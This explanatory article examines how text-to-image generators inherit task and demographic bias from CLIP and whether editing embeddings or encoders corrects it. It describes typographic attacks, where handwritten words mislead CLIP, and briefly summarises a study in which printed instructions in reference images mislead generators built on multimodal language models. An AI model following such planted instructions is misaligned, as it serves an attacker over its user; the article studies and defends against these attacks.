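# Bias that text-to-image generators inherit from CLIP, and whether editing embeddings can correct it

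## What is CLIP, and how do image generators use it?

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It first has to convert the prompt into numbers, and many generators have used CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI released in 2021, to do this. CLIP converts both images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers), usually called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together.

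OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the internet, and CLIP's embeddings reflect patterns in that data, including biases. An image's embedding can favour one correct description of the picture over equally correct ones, which is known as task bias. The embedding of a word such as "nurse" can also lean towards one gender or race although the word specifies neither, which is a demographic bias. A generator built on CLIP may reproduce either bias in its pictures. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the embedding before the generator uses it, but whether that can work depends a good deal on where the embedding enters the generator.

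### How OpenAI trained CLIP

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The networks exchange no information and share only the space in which their outputs lie.

OpenAI's paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training CLIP on 400 million image–caption pairs in batches of 32,768. For a batch of N pairs, the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors. The training program then computes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every text vector, which gives N × N values. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A batch of 32,768 pairs gives over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs.

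The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is low when real pairs have a high similarity and all other combinations a low one. For image number i, with vector I and caption vectors T, it is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s\cdot\cos(I_i,T_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\cdot\cos(I_i,T_j))}$$

where s is a multiplier that is itself adjusted during training, up to a cap of 100. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of the N on offer. As it approaches 1, the loss approaches 0. The program repeats the calculation in the other direction, with one caption and N competing images, and averages the two.

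Under this formula, the right caption only has to score higher than the other captions in the batch, so an image embedding doesn't have to record everything in the picture. If a photograph shows a shop sign and only the right caption mentions the words on it, an embedding that captures those words and little else is enough to identify that caption.

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it never received labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category, the text encoder embeds the captions, and the program compares each caption's embedding with the image's. In an invented example, a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog", 0.25 with "a photo of a wolf" and 0.24 with "a photo of a cat". The program multiplies these by 100 to get 27, 25 and 24, then applies the softmax function, which raises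 e to the power of each number and divides by the sum. The results are 84.4% for the dog, 11.4% for the wolf and 4.2% for the cat, so a difference of only 0.02 in cosine similarity gives the dog more than seven times the wolf's percentage. With this procedure, CLIP labelled 76.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories. However, the softmax percentages always add up to 100% across the captions supplied, so one caption can score far above the others even if all of them are true of the image.

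### From prompt to picture

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models. Their developers add noise to training pictures and train a network, the denoiser, to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, and an encoder converts the prompt into an embedding. The denoiser takes the noisy image and the embedding and predicts a slightly cleaner image. The program repeats this step until the picture is clean. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026), a study of bias correction, used 26 such steps with the generator FLUX.1-dev. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

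The prompt affects the picture only through its embedding. The denoiser fills in whatever the embedding leaves open, using the statistics of its training images. "A photo of a nurse" doesn't specify a gender, but a recognisable nurse in a picture will usually look like a man or a woman.

Most diffusion models also exaggerate the effect of the embedding through classifier-free guidance. The denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program amplifies the difference between them. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) note in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, that guidance makes images more realistic but less diverse.

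### The text encoder as the source of conditioning

Image generators most often use CLIP through its text encoder. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) outline how this practice developed in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*. Early models, such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion, used a sequence of CLIP embeddings with one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The denoiser received this sequence through attention, which lets each region of the image draw on particular tokens. Later models added the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. The next generation paired CLIP with T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone.

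In FLUX.1, released by the German company Black Forest Labs in 2024, the two encoders have separate jobs. T5 supplies the token sequence. CLIP supplies only the pooled embedding, which a small network combines with the number t of the current denoising step:

$$\mathbf{y} = \text{MLP}(t, \text{CLIP}(\mathbf{p})), \qquad \text{Mod}(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{y}) = \alpha(\mathbf{y})\cdot\mathbf{s} + \beta(\mathbf{y})$$

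Here **p** is the prompt and **s** is the combined sequence of text and image tokens. The vector **y** determines how much the denoiser's layers scale (α) and shift (β) that sequence. CLIP therefore acts on the whole picture rather than on any one word or region. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large relies on CLIP more heavily. The model card on Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 large* page lists two CLIP text encoders, with a 77-token limit, alongside T5.

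To measure how much CLIP still contributes in such a mixed design, Starodubcev and colleagues replaced its pooled embedding with zeros and tested 1,000 short prompts (10 tokens) and 1,000 long ones (77 tokens). In FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, this lowered the score on ImageReward, an automatic estimate of human preference, from 6.2 to 4.5 for short prompts but barely changed it for long ones (10.3 with CLIP, 10.4 without). In HiDream-Fast, which combines CLIP with the language model Llama, removing CLIP made no difference at either length, whereas removing Llama ruined the images.

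Sambandham and Schön correct the CLIP embedding of FLUX.1-dev because they think it holds global attributes of the picture, including demographics, while T5 governs the finer linguistic structure. The removal experiment makes this plausible for short prompts, such as the neutral prompts used in bias research ("a photo of a nurse"), but doubtful for long ones. However, the experiment did not record the gender or race of the people depicted. Even if the CLIP embedding has little influence in normal use, editing it can still change the picture. When Starodubcev and colleagues amplified the difference between the conditioning vectors for "long hair" and "short hair" and added it, the hair in the picture changed accordingly.

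### The image embedding as a blueprint

DALL-E 2 uses CLIP in another way. Its design, unCLIP, splits generation into two stages. A first network, the prior, predicts from the caption what the CLIP *image* embedding of a suitable picture would be. A diffusion decoder then turns this embedding into an actual picture. With x for the picture, y for the caption and z for the image embedding, Ramesh and colleagues write

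$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

The first factor is the decoder and the second is the prior. The diffusion version of the prior generates two candidate embeddings and keeps the one that better matches the CLIP embedding of the caption. CLIP stays frozen throughout.

CLIP places texts and images in the same space, and a caption's embedding is close to that of a matching picture, but the two are not interchangeable. When OpenAI's team left out the prior and gave the decoder the text embedding instead of an image embedding, the results were usable but clearly worse. The FID, which measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones, was 16.55 without the prior and 7.99 with it. The decoder can also receive the caption directly. The team kept this channel hoping it would supply what CLIP fails to capture, such as which adjective belongs to which noun, but found that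 it offered little help there.

A decoder of this kind can work without a prompt. The user can embed an existing picture and decode the embedding several times to get variations on the original. The details that stay the same across the variations are the ones the embedding recorded, so comparing them shows what CLIP captured about the image. Reference-image adapters also start from a picture's embedding. IP-Adapter, a small add-on for Stable Diffusion published in 2023, converts the picture's CLIP embedding into a few extra tokens, which the denoiser uses alongside the text.

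### The similarity score as a guide

CLIP can also steer a generator without being part of it. StyleCLIP (2021) works with StyleGAN, an image generator that doesn't take text input. In its simplest version, StyleCLIP starts with a generated face and a description of the desired change. It computes the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings, then gradually adjusts the numbers from which StyleGAN generates the face to increase that similarity. Other methods adjust a diffusion model's partly generated image in the same way. These methods use CLIP's text encoder for the description and its image encoder for the image being changed.

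Developers can also use CLIP's similarity scores to select a generator's training images. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a "CLIP Filter" that discards images whose captions fit them poorly according to CLIP. The finished generator has no CLIP encoder, so if this filter introduces a skew, there is no CLIP embedding to edit during generation.

### Which current generators still use CLIP

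Some image generators encode the prompt with a model other than CLIP. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that Google's Imagen already used a very large T5 model in 2022. Since 2025, newer systems have moved to vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Qwen-Image-2.0 encodes the prompt with a frozen Qwen3-VL. FLUX.2 uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, according to Black Forest Labs' announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025). The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* describes this encoder as the replacement for CLIP.

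The generators known to contain CLIP now rank well behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks 165 models, the newest from September 2026. FLUX.1-dev is 129th, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 130th, DALL-E 2 163rd, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last. FLUX.2-dev, which does not contain CLIP, is 41st. In one of Arena's (2026) text-to-image rankings, dated 21 November, FLUX.1-dev is 83rd and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 85th out of 87.

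It is often impossible to tell whether the top-ranked image generators use CLIP. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 leads the Artificial Analysis ranking, which gives no information on encoders. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-3.0 without weights or a technical report, according to the web page *Qwen Image 3.0*. Research on CLIP's role is therefore largely about older open models. These models are still used, though. As late as November 2025, Black Forest Labs called FLUX.1-dev "the most popular open image model globally".

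### Two kinds of bias, and the routes open to them

Demographic bias is a skew in gender, race, age or a similar attribute that the prompt did not ask for, as when "a photo of a CEO" yields almost only men. Such associations can be present in both text and image embeddings, so they can reach a picture through the text encoder, a decoded image embedding or a similarity score. A generator can also learn them without CLIP, because its denoiser is itself trained on web images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found that simple co-occurrences in one such web dataset predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Task bias is confined to the image side. *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick, 2022) introduced the term and gives the example of a photograph with a building, a person standing and the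 written word "note". All three labels are correct, but CLIP's embedding of the photograph lies closest to "stand". Rewording the labels cannot move that embedding, because the text encoder has no influence on the image encoder. For the same reason, a generator that takes only text embeddings from CLIP, as Stable Diffusion does in ordinary use, cannot inherit task bias from them. A program can inherit it if it decodes an image embedding, as DALL-E 2 and IP-Adapter do, or scores pictures by their similarity to a text, as StyleCLIP does. Menon and colleagues argue that DALL-E 2 does inherit the bias, but they show only a single published example, in which the reference image contained many different things and the decoder produced mainly objects related to the words written in it.

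## What is task bias in CLIP, and how was it measured?

CLIP has task bias when its embedding of an image is much closer to the correct label for one task than to the correct labels for others. To measure this, Menon and colleagues checked which of two correct labels for a photograph was closer to its image embedding. One photograph had the labels "building" for an object in it, "stand" for what someone is doing, and "note" for the text that appears. CLIP's image encoder receives only the picture, so it has no information about which task the user has in mind. An unbiased embedding would be about equally close to all three labels, but this one was much closer to "stand".

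### Building the dataset

The measurement needs images with reliable labels for at least two tasks. OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million photographs, has labels for objects and for the relationships between them, and another team had labelled the writing in some of the pictures. Menon and colleagues combined these labels into four datasets, each of which sets two tasks against each other:

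- objects against written text (175,335 images)
- people against actions (89,626 images)
- written text against actions (56,027 images)
- objects against actions (8,611 images).

For the comparison with written text, the researchers used the object with the largest bounding box, the rectangle that marks an object's position, because many pictures contain several objects. They also replaced all gendered labels with "Person". OpenImages has no separate field for actions, so they took these from its relationship triples, which consist of a first item, a relationship and a second item. They kept the triples that began with a person. If the relationship was a verb such as "read", they used it as the action. If it was "is", they used the attribute that followed, such as "jump". For the comparison of objects with actions, they also discarded triples whose second item was another person.

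### How the probe works

The probe is ordinary zero-shot classification with the two correct labels as the only options. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.26 with "building" and 0.29 with "standing" (invented numbers). Multiplying these similarities by the usual 100 and applying softmax gives 4.7% for "building" and 95.3% for "standing". A photograph equally close to both labels would score 50% for each.

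The probe measures which task the embedding is biased towards, and how strongly. It does not measure accuracy, because both labels are correct.

### Strong preferences in single images, a near-even split overall

Menon and colleagues plotted the scores as histograms and found that the counts were highest at the two ends, where one label gets nearly all of the score. The favoured task was often surprising. In some large scenes, the embedding was closest to a few small words in the image, and in others it was closer to a minor object than to an obvious action.

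However, the preference varied from image to image. In the test set, a randomly chosen tenth of each dataset, the embedding was closer to the object for 50.28% of images and to the written text for 49.72%. If CLIP had consistently favoured objects, the split would have been more like 90 to 10.

| Comparison | Images in the dataset | Split on the test images | Change after rewording the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
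| Objects / written text | 175,335 | 50.28% / 49.72% | −9.22% / +11% |
| Objects / actions | 8,611 | 48.68% / 51.32% | −37.5% / +29.6% |
| Actions / written text | 56,027 | 43.70% / 56.30% | +7.28% / +14.7% |

The comparison between objects and actions used only about 860 test images, so chance alone could explain the small lead for actions. Written text's lead over actions, measured on about 5,600 test images, is too large to be explained by chance. CLIP therefore leans towards text in this comparison, though far less than the histograms for single images might suggest.

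The near-even splits also apply only to these tasks. *Two Effects, One Trigger*, a study of models like CLIP, reports that they are surprisingly poor at recognising attributes and that earlier research blamed a bias towards objects. Menon and colleagues did not test attributes such as colour or material as a separate task.

The direction of the bias is somewhat predictable, although the study calls it unpredictable. In an appendix, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict whether CLIP would favour the object or the text. Always guessing the more common answer was right 54.9% of the time. A network given only the picture reached 61.4%, and one given only CLIP's image embedding reached 71.7%. The picture-based network had no prior training, so a stronger one might do better.

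The histograms may also exaggerate the preferences, because the softmax turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score. Suppose the differences in cosine similarity were normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Most images would then be almost equally close to both labels. But with CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, the scores would still cluster at both ends, and nearly half of the images would give one label more than 90%. The peaks could therefore come from embeddings that are only slightly closer to one label than to the other.

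### Why rewording the labels did not help

Menon and colleagues tried to correct the bias by stating the task in the labels. They put "This is a photo of text which reads" before written words, "This is a photo of someone who is" before actions, and "This is a photo of a" before objects. They tested several versions and kept the best.

The results were inconsistent. For text against actions, the share of images with the intended answer rose by 14.7% for text and 7.28% for actions. For objects against text, it rose by 11% for text but fell by 9.22% for objects. The largest changes were in objects against actions, where the share fell by 37.5% for objects and rose by 29.6% for actions. The study does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. One likely reason for the last result is that every picture in that dataset contains a person, so the words "someone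 who is" already describe the picture, whatever action follows.

CLIP encodes images and text separately, so rewording the labels changes only the labels' embeddings. This can change which label is closer to the image, but a generator that decodes the image embedding into a new picture would still receive the same vector.

This limitation comes from CLIP's design, and other encoders do accept instructions. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder whose output depends on a written instruction. Adding the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" significantly raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text stickers.

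### Typographic attacks as a case of task bias

OpenAI researchers described one form of the problem in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), before the term "task bias" existed. In what they called typographic attacks, someone adds writing to a picture and CLIP labels the picture according to the writing. In one example from OpenAI's summary of the research, dollar signs added to a picture of a dog caused CLIP to label it a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often had the same effect, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

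The researchers traced this to multimodal neurons, units in the network that respond to the same concept in different forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The unit behind the piggy-bank error responds to both pictures of piggy banks and dollar signs. Later layers that rely on such a unit can't easily distinguish an object from its name.

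Menon and colleagues regard typographic attacks as a special case of task bias. The written word would be the right answer if the user had asked what the writing says, but the user asked about the object. They expect attackers to exploit other pairs of tasks in the same way, and call the wider group "ambiguity attacks". The error can also occur without an attacker. ImageNet has the categories "baseball player" and "swing", and CLIP labelled one picture of a baseball player "swing", which describes the action.

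### Do newer encoders still have this weakness?

Most of them do, but to very different degrees. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 CLIP-like encoders on 1,162 photographs of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". Like Menon and colleagues, they compared each image embedding with two labels, here the object and the written word. They also made a second version of every photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note.

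On average, the encoders chose the object about 26 percentage points less often when the writing was visible. The table gives some of Westerhoff and colleagues' results. ViT-L and ViT-B are larger and smaller versions of the same type of network, and the final number is the size in pixels of the patches the encoder divides the picture into.

| Encoder | Training data | Object chosen, writing covered | Object chosen, writing visible |
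|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI's original data | 99.14% | 40.14% |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 99.05% | 62.53% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | LAION-2B | 99.40% | 70.89% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | WebLI | 99.22% | 81.40% |
| ViT-B-16 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.02% | 88.72% |
| ViT-B-16 | CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 98.54% | 71.15% |

OpenAI's original models did worst, and SigLIP, a later family trained with a different loss, did much better. The number of parameters had no noticeable effect, but encoders with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because smaller patches make letters easier to recognise. The image generator Kandinsky uses one of the vulnerable encoders in the table, ViT-bigG-14.

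The last two rows suggest that a CLIP model can acquire the weakness from another CLIP model used to filter its training data. Both encoders have the same architecture, but the second was trained only on images that OpenAI's CLIP rated as matching their captions well. An image with its caption printed on it would probably score well, and training on many such images would make a model more likely to learn to read. Two other filters, based on overlap with ImageNet categories, did not have this effect, and their encoders chose the object in 91.82% and 90.96% of cases.

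A small drop doesn't always mean a better encoder. The encoders trained on the smallest versions of CommonPool chose the object about 75% of the time whether or not the writing was visible, probably because they had not learned to read. They were also much worse at recognising objects.

Studies from 2026 confirm that the problem persists, although they partly retest older models. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined five encoders trained on LAION-2B, a dataset from 2022. On average, the encoders correctly labelled 81.5% of ordinary test images, but only 45.6% to 57.7% of the images in four collections with misleading text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also finds that irrelevant text shifts CLIP's image embeddings towards the meaning of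 the words. Changing the vision encoders of several large vision-language models to counter this shift made the models' answers about such images more accurate.

### Could the labels themselves cause the preferences?

The probe compares an image with two labels, and one label may lie closer to image embeddings in general, for example because it is more common in captions. "Person" appears in far more captions than the name on a particular shop sign. Menon and colleagues did not measure how close each label lies to images it does not describe, so they cannot separate this effect from a bias in the image embedding.

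In the researchers' own rewording experiment, the image embeddings did not change, so the entire 37.5% fall for objects came from the labels. A change of that size would turn the near-even split between objects and actions into a clear majority for actions, so the even split depends partly on the wording. For these figures, the researchers placed "This is a photo of a" before every label, which fits "building" better than "standing".

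The appendix experiment gives some evidence that the image embedding contributes as well, because the classifier reached 71.7% without the labels as input. But the classifier could have used the embedding to predict which labels a picture was likely to have, so the result is not conclusive.

The sticky-note experiment provides the missing control for comparing written text with objects. Westerhoff and colleagues kept the labels and the scene the same and changed only the writing, and the share of cases in which OpenAI's ViT-L-14 chose the object fell by 59 percentage points. Neither word frequency nor the choice of labels can explain this drop, because any general advantage of "taxi" over "clock" would be present whether or not the writing was covered. Goh and colleagues also confirmed typographic attacks with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values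 and need no captions.

The study has no such control for objects versus actions. That would require comparing pictures of the same scene, with and without the action, to the same two labels. The evidence for task bias is therefore much stronger for written text than for actions.

### Missing information or only a ranking?

An image embedding that is closest to "note" may have lost the information about the building and the standing person, or it may still contain it. The difference matters for image generation because a decoder can't restore details that the embedding has lost, but it might be able to use details that are only less prominent. Menon and colleagues warn that the embedding "simply may not contain the information needed" for the other tasks. Their histograms can't show whether the information is missing, because a similarity of 0.26 with "building" and 0.29 with "standing" gives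 a lopsided score even if both similarities are far above those of unrelated labels.

The best evidence that the object often remains in the embedding comes from a method that changes only the text. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained one new word to go before each category name, as in "a photo of a [new word] dog". They pasted wrong labels onto pictures and, with both encoders frozen, adjusted the word's vector until CLIP chose the right category more often. A second training goal kept the results on unaltered pictures close to the original ones.

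On photographs of real objects with misleading writing, accuracy rose from 46.82% to 64.52%. On ordinary pictures it fell slightly, from 61.55% to 60.91%. The new word did not change the image embeddings, so they must already have contained enough information to identify the object in many of the pictures that CLIP had mislabelled. The hand-written phrases failed, but wording optimised by a program can correct the ranking in many cases.

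Experiments inside the encoder also support this. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted wrong labels onto pictures and trained linear probes on the class token, the vector that collects information from the whole picture and that CLIP uses to compute the final embedding. In the last layer, the probes identified the pasted word more than 99% of the time. Separate probes for the object improved gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. The class token therefore carries information about both the object and the word, although some of it could be lost when CLIP computes the embedding.

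Hufe and colleagues traced the written word to a small number of attention heads, the units that move information between parts of the picture. When Liu and colleagues stopped such heads from passing on information from the picture, average accuracy on one collection of attacked images rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. Because this intervention produces a new embedding, it shows that the encoder had recognised the object, but not how much information about the object the original embedding retained.

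On pictures with digitally added text, Azuma and Matsui's artificial word raised CLIP's accuracy from 34.59% to 44.20%, compared with 61.55% without the text. The remaining gap could be due to information missing from the embedding or to the limits of what one added word can do. All of these experiments concern writing and objects, so they do not show whether an embedding close to an object label still contains the action.

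## Does task bias reach generated images, and can a changed representation remove it?

Menon and colleagues argue that DALL-E 2 inherits task bias because it generates an image from a CLIP image embedding. If the encoder records mainly what one task requires, they reason, the decoder has little other information to use. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether the other content is missing from the embedding or only outweighed.

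Their only evidence is the example mentioned earlier from the unCLIP paper, in which objects that match the writing dominate the decoded picture. They did not decode any images themselves, count how often this happens, or compare the result with the same picture without the writing. The missing objects may have disappeared for another reason, because the decoder makes mistakes with other pictures too. Ramesh and colleagues show reconstructions in which two objects swap colours or change relative size, and suspect that the CLIP embedding doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object.

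### The labelled apples

The unCLIP paper also reports a test with the opposite result. Ramesh and colleagues used photographs from OpenAI's earlier research on typographic attacks, which showed a Granny Smith apple with a written label on it. When the label read "iPod", CLIP gave 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet when the decoder made variations of this photograph, it still produced apples most of the time and never produced an iPod. A label reading "pizza" hardly misled CLIP itself, which gave "pizza" 5.66%.

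The classifier and the decoder use the same embedding differently. The classifier only compares it with the candidate captions, and a difference of about 0.085 in cosine similarity is enough to produce a split of 99.98% to 0.02%. The embedding may therefore still be quite close to "Granny Smith", and it was closer to that caption than to "pizza", which scored 0%. The decoder receives all 1,024 numbers of the embedding and doesn't choose between captions. It learned from pictures paired with their embeddings, and an ordinary photograph of an iPod would have a different embedding from a photograph of an apple with "iPod" written on it.

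In this case, the written word seems to have outweighed the object without erasing it. Another experiment in the paper suggests that this may be common. Ramesh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which sorts the variation in a set of vectors from the largest patterns to the smallest. They decoded embeddings from only the first 20 components, then from 30, and so on up to 320. The first components recovered roughly what kinds of objects a scene contained, and later ones added shapes and details. For one scene, the early components indicated food and perhaps a container, and the later ones indicated tomatoes and a bottle. The embedding therefore seems to store the kind of object more robustly than details and arrangement.

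The apple test is small, though, and the paper gives no exact counts. The test also doesn't fully isolate the embedding. To make variations, the program starts from a noise pattern computed from the original picture, which holds details that the embedding lacks. The program then adds fresh randomness, which weakens the original's influence, but part of the apple could still have come from the starting pattern. Decoding the same embedding from new noise would test whether the embedding alone can produce the apple.

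### Written words in reference images

Later research found that writing in a reference image affects the output of generators that use CLIP's image encoder. In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed single words on celebrity portraits and gave the portraits to four generators as references. The generators were an unCLIP model and three versions of IP-Adapter, built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev. The text prompt in the main experiment asked only for the look of an old film photograph, so anything in the generated image related to the printed word had to come from the reference.

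The effect was measured with CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture fits a text by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. For the nouns "hat", "flower" and "glasses", the average score across the four generators rose from about 16 to 21.5. The average rise was only 1.8 points for three verbs, such as "scream", and 1.2 points for three adjectives, such as "tired". The unCLIP model had the largest rise for the nouns, at 6.1 points, compared with 4.9 to 5.2 for the versions of IP-Adapter. When the lettering was very small, the score for "hat" barely changed, which suggests that the encoder has to be able to read the word.

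A written word can have this effect because CLIP's image encoder represents it partly as the thing it names. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) showed this in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* using only the image encoder. They made a picture of each category's written name and compared photographs with these pictures. The closest picture showed the right word for 10.58% of photographs on ImageNet and 15.58% on Places365, a collection of scenes, compared with less than 0.3% by chance. A picture of the word "playground" therefore tends to lie near photographs of playgrounds in CLIP's embedding space, and a decoder given an embedding shifted towards "hat" may well draw a hat.

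However, CLIPScore has the same weakness as the generators. If a generator copies the lettering into its output, CLIP detects the word there and the score rises, even if nobody in the picture is wearing a hat. Cheng and colleagues also used the FID to compare these outputs with outputs from the clean portraits, but it measures only how different they are, not what has changed. The published example pictures show changes in content. To find out how often this happens, people would have to look at the pictures and count those in which someone is wearing a hat.

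These results are compatible with the apple test. Cheng and colleagues measured whether the word's meaning enters the picture, not whether the original content disappears, and a word can add a hat to a portrait without replacing the portrait. Together, the two studies support a weaker claim than Menon and colleagues make. Writing in a reference image can influence the output more than the user wants, but there is little evidence that it removes everything else.

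Cheng and colleagues report that printed words such as "African" and "Asian" also skew the demographics of the generated people. This skew comes from the encoder responding to a word in the reference image, so it can occur even if the generator has no demographic bias of its own.

A follow-up, *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), replaced the single words with short instructions. It tested the same open generators and two commercial systems, from OpenAI and ByteDance, and found that the instructions could mislead all of them. The commercial results provide little evidence about CLIP, because the study classes those systems as generators based on multimodal language models. Such a model may follow a printed instruction much as it would a typed one.

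### What a correction can recover

The place where a correction acts limits what it can achieve. Suppose two pictures, x₁ and x₂, have exactly the same embedding under an encoder f. Any edit h that uses only the embedding must then give the same result for both:

$$f(x_1)=f(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; h(f(x_1))=h(f(x_2))$$

If one picture shows a red cube on a blue cube and the other shows the reverse, no such edit can let the decoder recover which colour was on top. The user could supply that information in words, but it would not come from the embedding. Editing a finished embedding can still help if the content is present but outweighed, as the apple seems to have been. The edit can strengthen the part that represents the object or weaken the part that represents the writing.

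Changing the encoder's input or inner layers avoids this limit because the encoder still has access to the whole image. The change can bring details into the embedding that would otherwise have been lost. But the new embedding has no more dimensions than the old one, so other details may be lost in exchange.

### Learned visual prompts

Menon and colleagues change the encoder's input and leave CLIP's parameters fixed. For each task, they train one "visual prompt", a small set of numbers that they combine with every image. In one version, the prompt is a border of learned pixels, one or five pixels wide, around the image. In the other, it is a single learned token inserted at the start of the encoder, next to the tokens that represent the image.

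The prompt is trained to bring the image embedding closer to the correct label for the chosen task than to the correct labels for other tasks. Slightly simplified, the objective for one image is

$$\max_{\phi}\;\log\frac{\exp\big(f_V(g_\phi(x))\cdot f_T(y_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(f_V(g_\phi(x))\cdot f_T(y_j)\big)}$$

Here x is the image, φ is the set of learned numbers, and g adds them to the image. The functions f_V and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. The labels y₁ to yₙ are all correct, one for each task, and y_k is the label for the task the user wants. The fraction is y_k's share of the softmax score. The labels differ from image to image, so a prompt tuned to one fixed label can't succeed. They also all begin with the same words, so the opening doesn't distinguish the label for the wanted task from the others.

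They trained a separate prompt for each task in each comparison, in one pass through the training images. The table gives the percentage of test images whose embedding was closer to the intended label. In each cell, the first number is for the prompt that favours the first task, and the second is for the prompt that favours the other.

| Visual prompt | Objects / written text | Objects / actions | Actions / written text |
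|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.28 / 49.72 | 48.68 / 51.32 | 43.70 / 56.30 |
| One-pixel border | 92.04 / 82.94 | 67.55 / 56.25 | 80.87 / 98.04 |
| Five-pixel border | 97.67 / 95.20 | 81.13 / 96.15 | 97.59 / 98.04 |
| One learned token | 99.46 / 99.15 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

A single token was thus enough to select the task almost perfectly. But this test is easier than it looks, because action labels are verbs, such as "reading", while object labels are nouns. A prompt could score 100% by moving every embedding towards verbs in general, even if the embedding of a picture of someone reading fitted "reading" no better than "swimming".

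Recognising the right object among many is a harder test. On about 17,000 images, CLIP alone chose the correct object in 20.5% of cases. The token trained to favour objects over text raised this to 27.5%, and the one-pixel border raised it to 37.3%. The five-pixel border hardly helped, at 20.8%, although it had been much better than the one-pixel border at selecting the task. Success at selecting a task is therefore a poor guide to how much an embedding reveals about the picture. Menon and colleagues suspect that the five-pixel border makes the image too unlike the ones CLIP was trained on.

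Even the rise to 37.3% is hard to interpret. The training and test images came from the same collection, in which some labels, probably including the merged label "Person", are much more common than others. A prompt that pulled every embedding slightly towards "Person" would raise accuracy without improving recognition. An average over all categories can't rule this out.

The attention maps, which show which parts of an image contribute most to its embedding, are better evidence that the prompts respond to the picture. In photographs of objects with sticky notes, the text prompt directed more attention to the notes and the object prompt more to the objects. The prompts had been trained on other images, so they had not just learned a position. However, the researchers show only selected examples.

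### Removing the written word from a finished embedding

Materzyńska and colleagues edit the embedding after the encoder produces it. They multiply it by a matrix W that keeps some directions of CLIP's 512-dimensional space and discards the rest. They trained one matrix to keep the directions CLIP uses to read text ("learn to spell") and another to remove them ("forget to spell").

For the second matrix, they pasted words onto ImageNet photographs. They trained W to keep each altered photograph close to the original and to the name of the object, and penalised it when pictures containing a word remained close to that word. A further term kept W nearly orthogonal, so that it mostly rotated the space and dropped directions instead of stretching it. Without that term, accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 12.9%.

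The two abilities were largely separable. CLIP's reading ability fitted into 64 dimensions, and the matrix for forgetting worked best with 256. After the change, CLIP matched a picture of a written word to the right word among about 20,000 in 1.4% of cases, down from 76.3%. Accuracy on photographs with pasted words rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, but on ordinary photographs it fell from 56.7% to 50.4%.

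One would expect this from an edit to a finished embedding. The projection adds no information about the object, and the loss on ordinary photographs indicates that it removes some. It helps with altered photographs because it also removes the writing that had outweighed the object.

### Switching off parts of the encoder

Other corrections act inside the encoder. Hufe and colleagues, who traced written words to a small number of attention heads, switch those heads off. They rank all heads by how much of their attention goes to text in a picture, then go down the list and switch off each head whose removal improves accuracy on pictures with pasted words. They stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point. The method requires no training, and it switched off only 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and 26 of 576 in the largest.

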